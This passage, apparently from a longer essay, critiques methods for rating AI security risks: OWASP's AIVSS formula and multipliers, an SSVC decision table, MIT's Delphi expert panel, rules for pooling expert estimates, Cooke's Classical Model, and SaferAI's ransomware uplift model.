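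The multiplier matters much less for flaws with a high base score, because it affects only the uplift. The tool misuse example would drop from 9.9 to 9.7 if nobody had found an exploit. Setting the multiplier to 0.50 in all ten of OWASP's examples would move five of them down a level, three from Critical to High and two from High to Medium.

OWASP used a multiplier of 0.97 in every example. *Beyond the Mandate* also used it for all 48 threats, because the study assessed proofs of concept rather than attacks seen in real deployments. The multiplier is always the same, so the scores don't show which threats are more likely.

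### The reasons for 0.97

OWASP recommends that assessors use 0.97 by default because, it argues, the distance between a proof of concept and an active attack is "negligible" for AI agents. Many attacks on agents are written in ordinary sentences, so reusing them takes no programming. AI systems can also turn a proof of concept, or even a description of a flaw, into a working attack.

Both points are plausible, but they concern how easily an attack could happen. Whether anyone carries it out also depends on what attackers want and whether the flaw is still unpatched. For example, the three Copilot flaws all had working exploits, but Microsoft patched them before any known attack.

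The argument also undermines the 0.50 multiplier. If an AI system can build an attack from a description alone, a flaw that someone has described but not yet exploited is nearly as close to an attack as one with a proof of concept, so its multiplier should also be close to 0.97. OWASP gives no reason for choosing 0.50 or for lowering the value from 0.91.

OWASP's arguments also don't justify 0.97 in particular. In version 0.5, OWASP gave a different reason for the number, which was that it represented a common situation in which a working exploit exists but is not yet widely used. CVSS 3.1 uses 0.97 for functional exploit code and 0.91 for unproven exploits, which may be where both values came from.

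### An attack that nobody has tried

The 0.50 halves the uplift for an unreported flaw. It is not a probability, and it doesn't mean that attackers are half as likely to use that flaw as one they are already exploiting. Suppose 40% of companies with an actively exploited flaw suffer an attack through it in a year, and 0.1% of companies with an unreported flaw do. An attack is 400 times as likely in the first group, but the formula would still only halve the uplift for the second and leave the base score alone. An untried attack on a flaw with a base score of 9.4 is therefore Critical, however unlikely anyone is to attempt it, unless the company has mitigations.

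"Unreported" also covers different situations. Attackers may never have thought of the method, may have tried it and failed, or may be using it unnoticed. The agent may also be so new that nobody has had time to look. These situations call for different estimates, but the formula gives them all 0.50. An assessor who thinks 0.7 is fairer can't record it, because OWASP's reporting format accepts only the three published values. This restriction could change a flaw's rating, since the invented flaw above would be High with any multiplier above about 0.62.

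The multiplier can also penalise a company for testing. If its own red team builds an exploit for the invented flaw, the score rises from 6.4 to 8.7, although neither the agent nor the attackers have changed. A company that did no testing could leave the score at 6.4. The default of 0.97 partly prevents this, but only if assessors use it when they know of no exploit. An attack that nobody has tried then gets the same multiplier as one with published instructions.

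### The mitigation floor

Even the best defences can lower a score by only 33%. OWASP says this is because agents behave in unpredictable ways that tested defences can't fully anticipate. It calls this 0.67 floor "provisional" and says the project's members agreed on it while designing the framework. OWASP plans to adjust it once organisations report how well their defences work.

Some floor makes sense, because attackers adapt, as they did in LLMail-Inject. But some defences remove an attack route completely. If an engineer removes the email assistant's ability to write to outside addresses, an attacker can't use it to email data to a stranger, however cleverly the injection is worded.

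Mitigation also limits how severe a flaw can be rated. The highest possible score is 10, so a flaw with strong mitigation can't score above 6.7 and is always Medium or Low. With partial mitigation the maximum is 8.3, so the flaw can't be Critical. The tool misuse example falls from 9.9 to 6.6 if an assessor judges the defences strong. For severe flaws, that one judgement can matter more than all ten factors together, and the assessor may have built the defences. OWASP does ask for evidence. The default multiplier is 1.00, which leaves the score unchanged, and a "strong" rating requires defences that someone has validated under real operating conditions.

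An assessor might also count the same safeguard twice. Requiring a person to approve every action lowers autonomy from 1 to 0 and the invented flaw's score from 8.7 to 8.1. If the assessor also treats the approval step as a partial mitigation, the score drops further, to 6.7.

### Adding and multiplying ordinal ratings

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, so users shouldn't average them across flaws and should treat scores within one severity level, such as 9.4 and 9.7, as equivalent.

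The warning is right, but it applies equally to the formula's inputs. None, partial and full are ordinal ratings, and the formula averages them when it divides the factor sum by ten. It also raises the base score by a percentage of the gap between that score and 10, which makes sense only if equal distances on the CVSS scale represent equal differences in severity.

Changing the value of "partial" can reverse the ranking of two agents with the same flaw. In this example, the flaw has a base score of 5.0 and a proof of concept. The first agent has all ten features in partial form, so its factors sum to 5.0 and it scores 7.4. The second has four features in full and none of the rest, so its factors sum to 4.0 and it scores 6.9. If OWASP had set "partial" at 0.3 instead of 0.5, which is still between "none" and "full", the first agent would score 6.5 and rank below the second. The definitions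 don't show that partial autonomy is worth half of full autonomy rather than 30% of it.

OWASP's advice about severity levels is also inconsistent. It treats the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 as meaningful, because the boundary between Medium and High lies between them, but not the difference between 9.4 and 9.7. An ordinal scale still ranks 9.7 above 9.4. The better reason to ignore that difference is that the inputs are too rough to support it, but that reason applies equally to 6.8 and 7.2. In the goal manipulation example, changing one factor by half a point was enough to cross the boundary between Medium and High.

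### The contributor survey

In December 2025, OWASP asked contributors to the project to rank its ten core risks for AI agents by severity. The formula does not use the survey results, but OWASP presents them as an "external validation signal". The word "external" overstates the respondents' independence, since they had helped to produce the framework.

They gave the highest rank to access control violation, in which an agent acts with permissions it shouldn't have. Unsafe interaction with critical systems and goal manipulation followed closely. Untraceability and cascading failures, in which one agent's error spreads to others, ranked low. OWASP's document lists the risks in descending order of "expert-assessed severity", but cascading failures are third in that list and goal manipulation is last. If the risks that OWASP describes together in the survey results count as ties, the rank correlation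 between the list and the survey is about 0.1, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

OWASP suggests that respondents ranked cascading failures low because these follow other failures, not because they do little damage. If so, respondents were rating a risk partly by its place in the chain of events, although the survey was supposed to measure severity.

The average scores for the ten risks were also close together. The gap between the highest and the lowest was 31% of the possible range. OWASP reads this as a sign that the risks are tightly connected, and as support for "a weighted, multi-factor scoring approach". (The ten factors in the formula have no weights, since each counts for up to one point.)

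The experts may have been unable to separate the risks, or they may have disagreed about them. A risk that half the respondents rank first and half rank last has the same average as one that everybody ranks in the middle. If each respondent ranked the risks from 1 to 10, about 11 people answering at random would typically produce a gap of 31%. With 100 people answering at random, the typical gap would be about 10%, so a gap of 31% would reflect a real but weak shared view. OWASP doesn't report how many people answered.

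Respondents probably weren't just guessing, because OWASP reports that they consistently put access control violation first. They seem to have agreed on the top risk, and perhaps on a few near it, but much less on the rest. The narrow gap doesn't show that the risks are connected. Testing that would require different questions, such as how much more likely a cascading failure becomes once an agent has the wrong permissions. If OWASP published the spread of individual answers for each risk, readers could at least distinguish disagreement from a shared belief that the risks are about equally severe.

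### A decision tree to go with the scores

OWASP is also developing a method with no arithmetic, based on Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). In SSVC, an assessor answers a few questions about a flaw and uses the answers to look up how soon to act. OWASP intends its method to supplement AIVSS scores.

CERT/CC's *AIVSS*, an unfinished draft from the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has three questions with three possible answers each. The first is about exploitation, and the answers are none known, a public proof of concept or active attacks. The second is whether the agent is a closely supervised "copilot", a "specialist" with significant autonomy in one area, or a "prime mover" that can direct other systems and change its own logic. The third is whether the damage would be contained, significant or critical. Each of the 27 combinations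 of answers leads to one of four outcomes: defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle (ahead of the normal schedule) or immediate.

If the email assistant counts as a copilot and a leak would do significant damage, a flaw with a public proof of concept gets a scheduled fix. If it counts as a specialist because it sends messages without approval, the fix is out-of-cycle. If two assessors disagreed, it would be about how much supervision the assistant has, which they can check.

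The draft also handles some untried attacks better than the formula does. It counts a flaw with a "well-known method of exploitation" as having a public proof of concept, so it would not rate a new assistant open to ordinary prompt injection as safer just because nobody had attacked it yet. A flaw with no known exploit still needs immediate action if the agent is a prime mover and the damage would be critical.

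The table and the formula give different weight to proofs of concept and active attacks. In the table, going from no known exploit to a proof of concept changes the outcome in three of the nine combinations of agent and damage, and going from a proof of concept to active attacks changes it in eight. In the formula, nearly all of the effect comes from the proof of concept, because OWASP considers the remaining step to an attack negligible. A team using both could therefore see a flaw's priority jump to immediate after the first real attack while its AIVSS score barely moved. The table's emphasis seems more sensible for deciding what to fix today, since many published exploits never lead to a known attack. But the table gives deadlines, not probabilities, so a team that wants to know how likely an untried attack is would still need an expert estimate.

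## A panel of 272 experts on 24 AI risks

Between September and November 2025, a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked 272 AI experts how much harm they expected from 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reported in June that the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if companies and governments carried on as usual.

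Many of the risks, such as job losses or the energy that data centres use, have little to do with attacks. Two directly concern security. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers attacks carried out with AI, and "AI security vulnerabilities" covers attacks on AI systems, such as prompt injection.

### Three rounds and five levels of harm

This Delphi study had three rounds. In October the experts saw how everyone had answered in September, along with the written reasons but no names. In November they saw the October answers. The feedback consisted of histograms, comments and summaries of the comments. An AI wrote at least one of the summaries. The survey form carried over each expert's earlier answers, so keeping an answer took no effort. The supplement's sample of feedback on severity comes from the November round only, so experts may have had just one chance to revise their severity answers after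 seeing other people's.

Experts rated each risk by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. Saeri and colleagues defined each level for ten areas of harm, including privacy and democratic norms. Physical and financial harm are the easiest to compare.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
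| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The points an expert assigned to "catastrophic" are their probability of a catastrophe by September 2030. Each expert assigned points once for "business as usual" and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to address AI risks. The team kept the description of the mitigations short to avoid steering the answers, and acknowledges that experts may have imagined different policies.

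### The probabilities

These are the mean probabilities of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest expected severity.

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
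| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | Above 5% |

Even with mitigations, the mean stayed above 5% for all 24 risks.

The count of 18 is somewhat uncertain. The interval for false information starts below 10%, which Saeri and colleagues call a descriptive reference level, not an objective threshold. Small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across that level.

The panel also didn't estimate the chance that at least one catastrophe happens. If eighteen risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But the risks overlap. For example, a bioweapon designed with AI could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the risks all covered the same few scenarios, the chance could be as low as 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk.

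The 5% minimum may come partly from the answer format, since an expert with no clear view may well put a few points in each of the five boxes. Even the AI welfare risk stayed above 5%, although the severity scale had no column for harm to AI and several experts wrote that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing.

### What the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks covers

A security team can't use the 21% as the likelihood of a major cyberattack, because the category covers malware together with autonomous, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Its attackers also range from lone criminals to national armies.

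Experts also read the threshold differently. One wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year, the rate at which losses would reach the catastrophic level of $100 billion in five years. An expert who reads the threshold this way should answer close to 100%, while one who imagines a single attack that kills a million people might reasonably say 1%. If a fifth of a panel said 100% and the rest said 1%, the mean would be 20.8%, almost exactly the published figure, even though no one on that panel gave an estimate near it.

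Another expert, commenting on a different risk, asked whether "harm" meant all harm or only harm that would not have happened without AI. For cyberattacks, the second quantity, the uplift, could be far smaller than the total.

The financial scale also has a gap. After pilot tests, the team raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year, but it left the upper limit of "severe" at $10 billion. One expert asked how to classify a loss between those amounts.

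### Who was on the panel

The team invited people from a database of researchers and conference attendees, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks and posted a public form for volunteers. It invited 826 people through the two routes it could track, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. To qualify, a person needed two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk.

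MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, professors, government policymakers and risk managers at large companies among the participants. Of those who gave their type of employer, 45% worked at universities and 4% at frontier AI companies. About 79% of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe.

Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so each severity figure comes from far fewer than 272 people. Eighty-four claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, and 34 in environmental harm.

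This selection probably pushes the estimates up. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts, and specialists may worry most about their own subject. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and cite research in which subject experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did. They also say their figures are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms. This is a loose check, because forecasts of 2% and 20% would count as agreeing.

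### Consensus on ratings, not on probabilities

Besides severity, the experts rated how vulnerable various groups and industries were to each risk and how responsible each group was for dealing with it, both on a scale from 1 to 5. For these ratings, Saeri and colleagues defined consensus as at least 90% of answers within one point of the median and more than 60% exactly on it.

Suppose 100 experts rate how vulnerable AI users are to fraud. Sixty-two choose 4, 20 choose 5, 12 choose 3 and 6 choose 2. The median is 4, with 94 answers within a point of it and 62 on it, so the panel has reached consensus. If eight of the 62 had chosen 5 instead, only 54 answers would be on the median and the panel would not have reached consensus. It would still have done so under the supplement, which gives the threshold for answers on the median as more than 50%.

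The panel reached consensus on 81% of the vulnerability ratings with a median of 5, but on only 14% of those with a median of 3. The consensus rule probably accounts for some of that difference, because a median of 5 requires at least half the experts to choose 5, while a median of 3 can occur even when ratings are spread evenly across the whole scale.

Saeri and colleagues set no such threshold for the probabilities. A good reason not to reuse the rule for ratings is that each expert had given a spread over five levels of harm, and testing for agreement on a single level would have discarded that information. "Within one point" would also make little sense for probabilities, because 1% and 2% are one point apart but differ by a factor of two. But the published means and averaged distributions don't show how far apart the individual experts were, and a simple measure such as the range of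 the middle half of the answers would have.

If all 84 specialists answered the question on weapons and cyberattacks, the interval of 15.1% to 27.5% roughly implies a standard deviation of nearly 30 percentage points in their answers. Since nobody can answer below zero and the mean is 21%, many experts must have given low probabilities and some very high ones. The median is therefore probably well below 21%. Saeri and colleagues write that experts diverged sharply over catastrophic outcomes, so the study's findings of consensus don't extend to likelihood.

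### Evidence or conformity

Saeri and colleagues don't report how much answers changed between rounds, but this could be calculated from the public data. In the published comments, one expert described raising the scores for competitive dynamics after reading other people's comments and concluding that pressure to cut corners on safety could lead to severe harm. Another wrote, about false information, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating". The team chose the comments to illustrate a range of reasoning, so counting them wouldn't show which reaction was more common.

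Experts may move towards the group because they misread a definition, because someone mentioned a fact they didn't know, or because they dislike being the odd one out. Anonymity removes the pressure to agree with a famous colleague, but a histogram still shows where the majority is. The panel saw the histograms and each other's reasons together, so the study can't separate these effects. A future study could show some experts only the histograms and others only the reasons. Strong convergence among those who saw only histograms would suggest that they were following the majority.

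It can be reasonable for experts to move their estimates toward those of other experts, whose opinions are also evidence. That evidence is weaker if the others are doing the same. Some procedures, such as the IDEA protocol, have experts discuss their reasons before each privately gives a second estimate.

The spread of answers can also shrink without anyone changing their mind. Of the 272 experts, 58 did not complete all three rounds. If people with unusual views were more likely to drop out, the remaining answers would be more alike.

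Even if the experts' estimates converged for good reasons, that wouldn't show they were accurate, and the outcomes will be a weak test of their accuracy. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe from cyberattacks or weapons, that will be consistent with a forecast of 21% as well as one of 1%.

### Pooling five estimates

Saeri and colleagues pooled the answers by taking the mean. With answers this far apart, another rule could give a very different number.

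Suppose five experts estimate the chance that a company suffers a certain attack within a year at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 30%. For another attack, all five say 3%.

| Rule | Calculation | Disputed attack | Agreed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the estimates and divide by five | 7.3% | 3% |
| Median | Take the middle estimate | 1% | 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Convert to odds, multiply, take the fifth root and convert back | 1.6% | 3% |

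For the geometric mean, each probability *p* becomes odds of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), so 30% becomes 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43. The fifth root of the product of the five odds is 0.0163, which converts back to a probability of 1.6%.

The disputed attack ranks first under the mean and second under the other two rules. If either attack would cost $10 million, the expected loss using the mean is $732,000 for the disputed attack and $300,000 for the agreed one. Using the median, the expected loss from the disputed attack is $100,000. The company would therefore spend its money differently depending on the rule, even though the experts' estimates are the same.

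Changing one estimate at a time shows what each rule is sensitive to.

| Estimates for the disputed attack | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 7.3% | 1% | 1.6% |
| Highest rises from 30% to 60% | 13.3% | 1% | 2.0% |
| Lowest falls from 0.1% to 0.001% | 7.3% | 1% | 0.6% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest answer. The geometric mean is very sensitive to low answers, and a single zero makes it zero. The median stays the same however extreme the highest and lowest answers are.

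The best pooling rule depends on why the experts disagree. If one of the five is right and nobody knows which, the mean is correct, because each estimate has a one-in-five chance of being the true probability. If all five are judging the same evidence and each is off by a random factor, the geometric mean makes more sense, because it averages factors. The median protects against an expert who misread the question, as some of the Delphi panel may have done, but it also ignores the one expert who knows about a new attack. Since the reason for the disagreement is often unknown, publishing all five estimates is more useful than publishing any single pooled number.

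### Cooke's method

All three rules treat the experts as equally good. The risk researcher Roger Cooke devised the Classical Model, a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The analyst knows the answers to these questions, but the experts don't.

*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) explains how the scoring works. A test question might be how many ransomware attacks hospitals in a certain country reported last year. The expert gives a low, a middle and a high number. The true value should be below the low number 5% of the time, below the middle number half the time and above the high number 5% of the time. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true value below the low number, nine between the low and middle numbers, nine between the middle and high numbers, and one above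 the high number.

The calibration score measures how far the expert's results are from that pattern. The analyst first calculates

T = 2N × the sum of s × ln(s ÷ p) over the four ranges,

where N is the number of questions, s is the share of true values that fell in a range and p is the share that should have. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance, according to a standard statistical distribution (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom).

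Suppose one expert's results are 2, 8, 8 and 2. T is then about 1.8 and the score is 0.62. For a more overconfident expert, whose ranges are too narrow, results of 4, 6, 6 and 4 give a T of 12.4 and a score of 0.006.

The analyst multiplies this score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, so experts can't score well just by giving ranges too wide to be useful. Experts whose calibration is below a cut-off get no weight. If the two experts above are equally informative and both meet the cut-off, the better-calibrated one gets about 100 times the weight of the other.

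Weights like these can determine which of two threats ranks higher. If the people who said 1% and 5% for the disputed attack each received half the weight based on their test results, the pooled estimate would be 3%, the same as for the agreed attack. If the person who said 30% received all the weight, the estimate would be 30%, ten times as high.

### Does weighting by performance work?

Testing experts seems worthwhile, because many of them do badly. Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation* reviewed 33 applications of the method between 2006 and March 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Cooke writes in *Resources*, a magazine published by the research institute Resources for the Future, that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status. The Delphi panel's members had qualified through job experience and publications,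 neither of which shows that events they rate at 10% happen about 10% of the time.

The evidence that weighting improves the pooled answer is good but partly circular. In an earlier analysis by Cooke and Louis Goossens, performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this analysis judged the results by the method's own scoring formula and on the same questions that had set the weights. A fairer test sets the weights with some of the questions and checks the pooled answers on the rest. Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment* describes such a comparison across 62 studies and concludes that performance weighting is worthwhile. Cooke took part in much of this research, so more tests by other people would help.

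Much of the benefit may not require test questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed 530 experts' answers to 580 test questions. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights, and then taking the median, improved by 46% on a simple combination of their middle estimates. Weighting the experts by performance raised the improvement to 65%. Most of the gain therefore came from asking experts how unsure they were, which the Delphi team also did.

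Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that when experts each give a single best guess, a few of their errors are so large that the average may never settle on a stable value, however many experts contribute. This problem can affect the mean of experts' guesses about financial losses, but not the mean of a set of probabilities, because no probability can exceed 100%.

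Critics doubt that a short test can identify the best experts. Bolger and Rowe, cited in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), argue that ten questions are too few to tell whether someone is calibrated. They calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two people's calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

### Test questions for attacks with no record

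Cooke's method is hardest to use for attacks that nobody has tried, where it would help most, because test questions need known answers from the experts' own field and such attacks have no record to supply them. Structured expert judgement is not new to security. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, lists a 2012 paper on quantifying information security risks. But ordinary security has years of incident reports, while Grosse and colleagues could assemble only 32 AI security incidents in 2024.

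Analysts could ask about related subjects instead. Before publishing the results of a contest like LLMail-Inject, the organisers could ask experts what share of attacks would get past each defence. They could put the same questions to a language model standing in for an expert, as long as its training data didn't include the answers. Accurate answers would show that the expert or model understands how well injections work, but they would be weaker evidence about whether criminals will try, which is often the more uncertain part of the likelihood.

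Questions drawn from one contest would also be related. If that year's models were unusually resistant, an expert could be wrong on all 20 questions for the same reason, but the usual score counts this as 20 separate mistakes. In Calleo's simulations, it rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when questions were related in this way, when it should have rejected 5%. In three real social-science studies, 18 to 21 related questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, even a thousand questions are worth no more than about 15 independent ones.

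The method is also "fairly demanding", as Hanea and Nane put it in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. The Delphi team would have needed separate test questions for each of its 24 subjects, on top of a survey that was already long.

### Showing disagreement in a table

Without test questions, analysts can still show how much the experts disagreed, though this can be awkward. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) had 14 experts at a workshop rate the importance (not the likelihood) of possible AI security projects from 1 to 5. They converted the ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them, to reflect the wording of the scale.

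Going from 4 to 5 adds 90 points on the converted scale, so the standard deviation mostly reflects how many people chose 5. In the paper's example, seven 4s and three 5s have a standard deviation of 0.48 on the original scale and 43.5 on the converted one. Gekker and colleagues therefore measured disagreement on the original scale. They showed it beside each average as a colour, from white for full agreement to red for a panel split between 1 and 5, and put the numbers in an appendix.

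The colours avoid a misleading number, but they don't show how much the ranking depends on the conversion. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI ranked first with an average of 46.89, just ahead of sharing threat intelligence with AI companies, at 46.75. With at most 14 raters, only one set of ratings fits each average: four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2 for the deterrence strategy, and five 5s, six 4s and a 3 for intelligence sharing. On the original scale, intelligence sharing ranks higher, with an average of 4.3 against 4.0. A column with the number of experts who chose each rating would have shown this, and also that only nine of the 14 rated the deterrence strategy.

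## Nine cybersecurity experts estimate what AI adds to ransomware

The MIT panel gave one set of probabilities for everything from malware to nuclear weapons. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on managing AI risks, instead picked one kind of attack, broke it into parts and asked experts how much AI would change each part. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting model of ransomware attacks on medium-sized companies. It also describes models of eight other attacks, for which language models gave the estimates instead of experts. All nine attacks are carried out with AI, and the models are meant to estimate uplift, which here means the extra damage that attackers do each year because they have AI.

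### Four factors

Each model multiplies four factors:

expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Treating them separately distinguishes different kinds of uplift. AI might bring in new gangs, let existing gangs attack more often, help more of their attacks succeed, or help them do more damage each time.

A scenario also specifies the attacker, the target and the method of attack. The team rated attackers on a scale of operational capacity (OC) from the research institute RAND. The scale rates operations, so the team gave each attacker the rating of the most demanding operation they could carry out.

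| Level | Typical attacker | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Invoice fraud by phishing |
| OC2 | One to three people with about $10,000 | Data theft with bought passwords; stealing passwords to sell |
| OC3 | About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Flooding a website with traffic; ransomware against medium-sized companies; ransomware against large ones |
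| OC4 | A leading state hacking unit | Sabotage of a small power utility; sabotage of a large one |
| OC5 | The top unit of a leading state | Espionage against a weapons manufacturer |

The nine experts considered the OC3 attack on companies with 75 to 250 employees. In this scenario, a gang rents its ransomware from a larger criminal business in return for a share of the ransoms. It breaks in through a known flaw in a web application, copies the company's data and then encrypts the files. The victim has to pay both to recover the files and to keep the stolen data private.

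The team measured uplift against a baseline without AI. The baseline has 10 gangs, each making 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success per attempt and about $0.8 million of damage per success. That comes to about $102 million of damage a year.

The team got the figure of 10 from a series of rough guesses. It started with about 700 groups and individuals who rent ransomware and assumed that 200 of these were ten-person gangs. It assumed that 40% of the gangs attack companies of this size, 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of those get in through a software flaw. This gives about nine gangs, which the team rounded up to 10. The team's plausible range is 1 to 40.

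The 200 attempts are a compromise between three figures. Ten people could manage about 150 attacks a year, records of past attacks suggested 350, and a gang that wanted one paid ransom a month would need 400. But the last two figures assume that 10% of attempts succeed. With the model's success rate of 6.4%, they would be about 550 and 625, both above the top of the team's plausible range, which is 500.

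As a check, the team compared the ransoms implied by the model, about $20 million a year, with an estimate of $813 million for all ransom payments worldwide in 2024. The model passes because its figure is below the worldwide total, but it would also have passed with ten times as many gangs.

### The steps of an attack

The chance of success comes from a list of steps that Murray and colleagues took from ATT&CK, the US non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' methods. ATT&CK groups these methods into 14 "tactics", or aims, such as getting into a network or spreading through it. The team kept a tactic only if failing at it would stop the attack and no other step already covered it, which left 11 for the ransomware scenario.

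| Step | What the gang has to do | Chance without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Find a company with a usable flaw | 100% |
| Resource development | Get the attack code, ransomware and servers | 100% |
| Initial access | Break in through the flaw | 60% |
| Execution | Run its own code on the company's machines | 50% |
| Privilege escalation | Get administrator rights | 70% |
| Discovery | Find the valuable data and the backups | 85% |
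| Lateral movement | Spread to other machines | 65% |
| Collection | Gather the data | 90% |
| Command and control | Stay in contact with its software in the network | 90% |
| Exfiltration | Copy the data out | 85% |
| Impact | Encrypt the files and disable the backups | 80% |
| Whole attack | | 6.4% |

The 6.4% is the product of the 11 percentages. It excludes the 30% chance that the victim then pays, which the baseline includes in the damage.

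Small differences between experts' estimates grow quickly when the probabilities of each step are multiplied. If an attack has eight steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 17% of the time. At 90% per step, it succeeds 43% of the time. An expert who estimates 90% per step therefore rates the whole attack 2.6 times as likely to succeed as an expert who estimates 80%.

The same happens with the ransomware figures. Hardly anyone could say with confidence whether a gang gets in 60% or 65% of the time, yet adding five percentage points to the chance of success at each of five steps (initial access, execution, privilege escalation, lateral movement and impact) raises the overall chance of success from 6.4% to 9.3% and the yearly damage from $102 million to about $150 million.

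Multiplying the percentages is correct only if each one is conditional, meaning the chance that a step works given that all the earlier steps worked. Experts can easily forget this when answering. Suppose half of all companies have poor defences, so that every step works 90% of the time, and the other half have good ones, so that every step works 30% of the time. Each step works 60% of the time on average, and multiplying eight such steps gives 1.7%. But the true success rate is about 22%, because an attacker who has got past the first few steps is almost certainly inside a poorly defended company, where the remaining steps are also likely to work. An expert who gave 60% for every step would underestimate the success rate by a factor of 13.

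Murray and colleagues asked experts for conditional estimates. They also asked for one number to cover every use of a tactic, even though a gang may have to move between machines several times in one attack. They acknowledge that this makes the question harder.

### From benchmark tasks to estimates

An estimate of uplift has to specify how capable the AI is, so the team used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench consists of real software flaws for which companies had paid the finders.

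For each factor, experts considered five tasks of increasing difficulty from one of the benchmarks. They had to imagine an AI that could solve a given task and all the easier ones but usually failed at anything harder. They then estimated, for example, how likely a gang with full access to that AI would be to get administrator rights. As Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, once the experts have linked tasks to estimates, anyone can use a new AI model's benchmark results to look up the estimate for it, without assembling another panel.

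The experts estimated ten factors: five of the steps, the chance of payment, the number of gangs, the attempts per gang, the size of the ransom and the cost of recovery. The team left out steps with a baseline of 85% or more, since AI could add little to them. Each factor had five tasks, so each expert had 50 estimates to make, each with a range and reasons.

Real models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty, which complicates the lookup. In the best BountyBench result the team knew of, an agent running on OpenAI's o3 solved tasks 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in the team's ranking of 47. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the team treated the agent as able to solve only the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved two of those and three harder ones.

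The human panel had not considered task 14, so the team used the hardest task below it that the panel had considered. The team gives that task's rank as 13 in one place and 16 in another. If 16 is right, the task was harder than task 14, the team should have used task 3 instead, and the panel's estimate for the AI of the time is probably too high. Either way, the estimate is out of date, because it reflects benchmark results from 2025 and models have improved a great deal since.

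### The IDEA protocol

The panel followed the IDEA procedure (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), a modified version of the Delphi method. Experts first study the material and make estimates alone. They then see and discuss each other's answers and make a second set of estimates in private, which the organisers combine mathematically.

For each quantity, an expert gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and the highest. For example, an expert might say that a gang with a certain AI has between a 65% and a 90% chance of getting administrator rights, with a best guess of 80% and 70% confidence in the range. Many other procedures ask for a range with a fixed confidence, such as 90%, and people tend to make such ranges too narrow. Letting experts choose the range first and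 then state their confidence in it is supposed to reduce this overconfidence.

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They wrote two rounds of estimates in their own time and met in an online workshop between the rounds. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, led the discussion and questioned the experts' reasons.

Unlike the members of the MIT panel, these experts talked to each other. Conversation makes it easier to discover that two people have read a question differently, but without anonymity experts may feel more pressure to conform. With only nine experts, each makes up 11% of the panel.

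### Two groups with the same evidence

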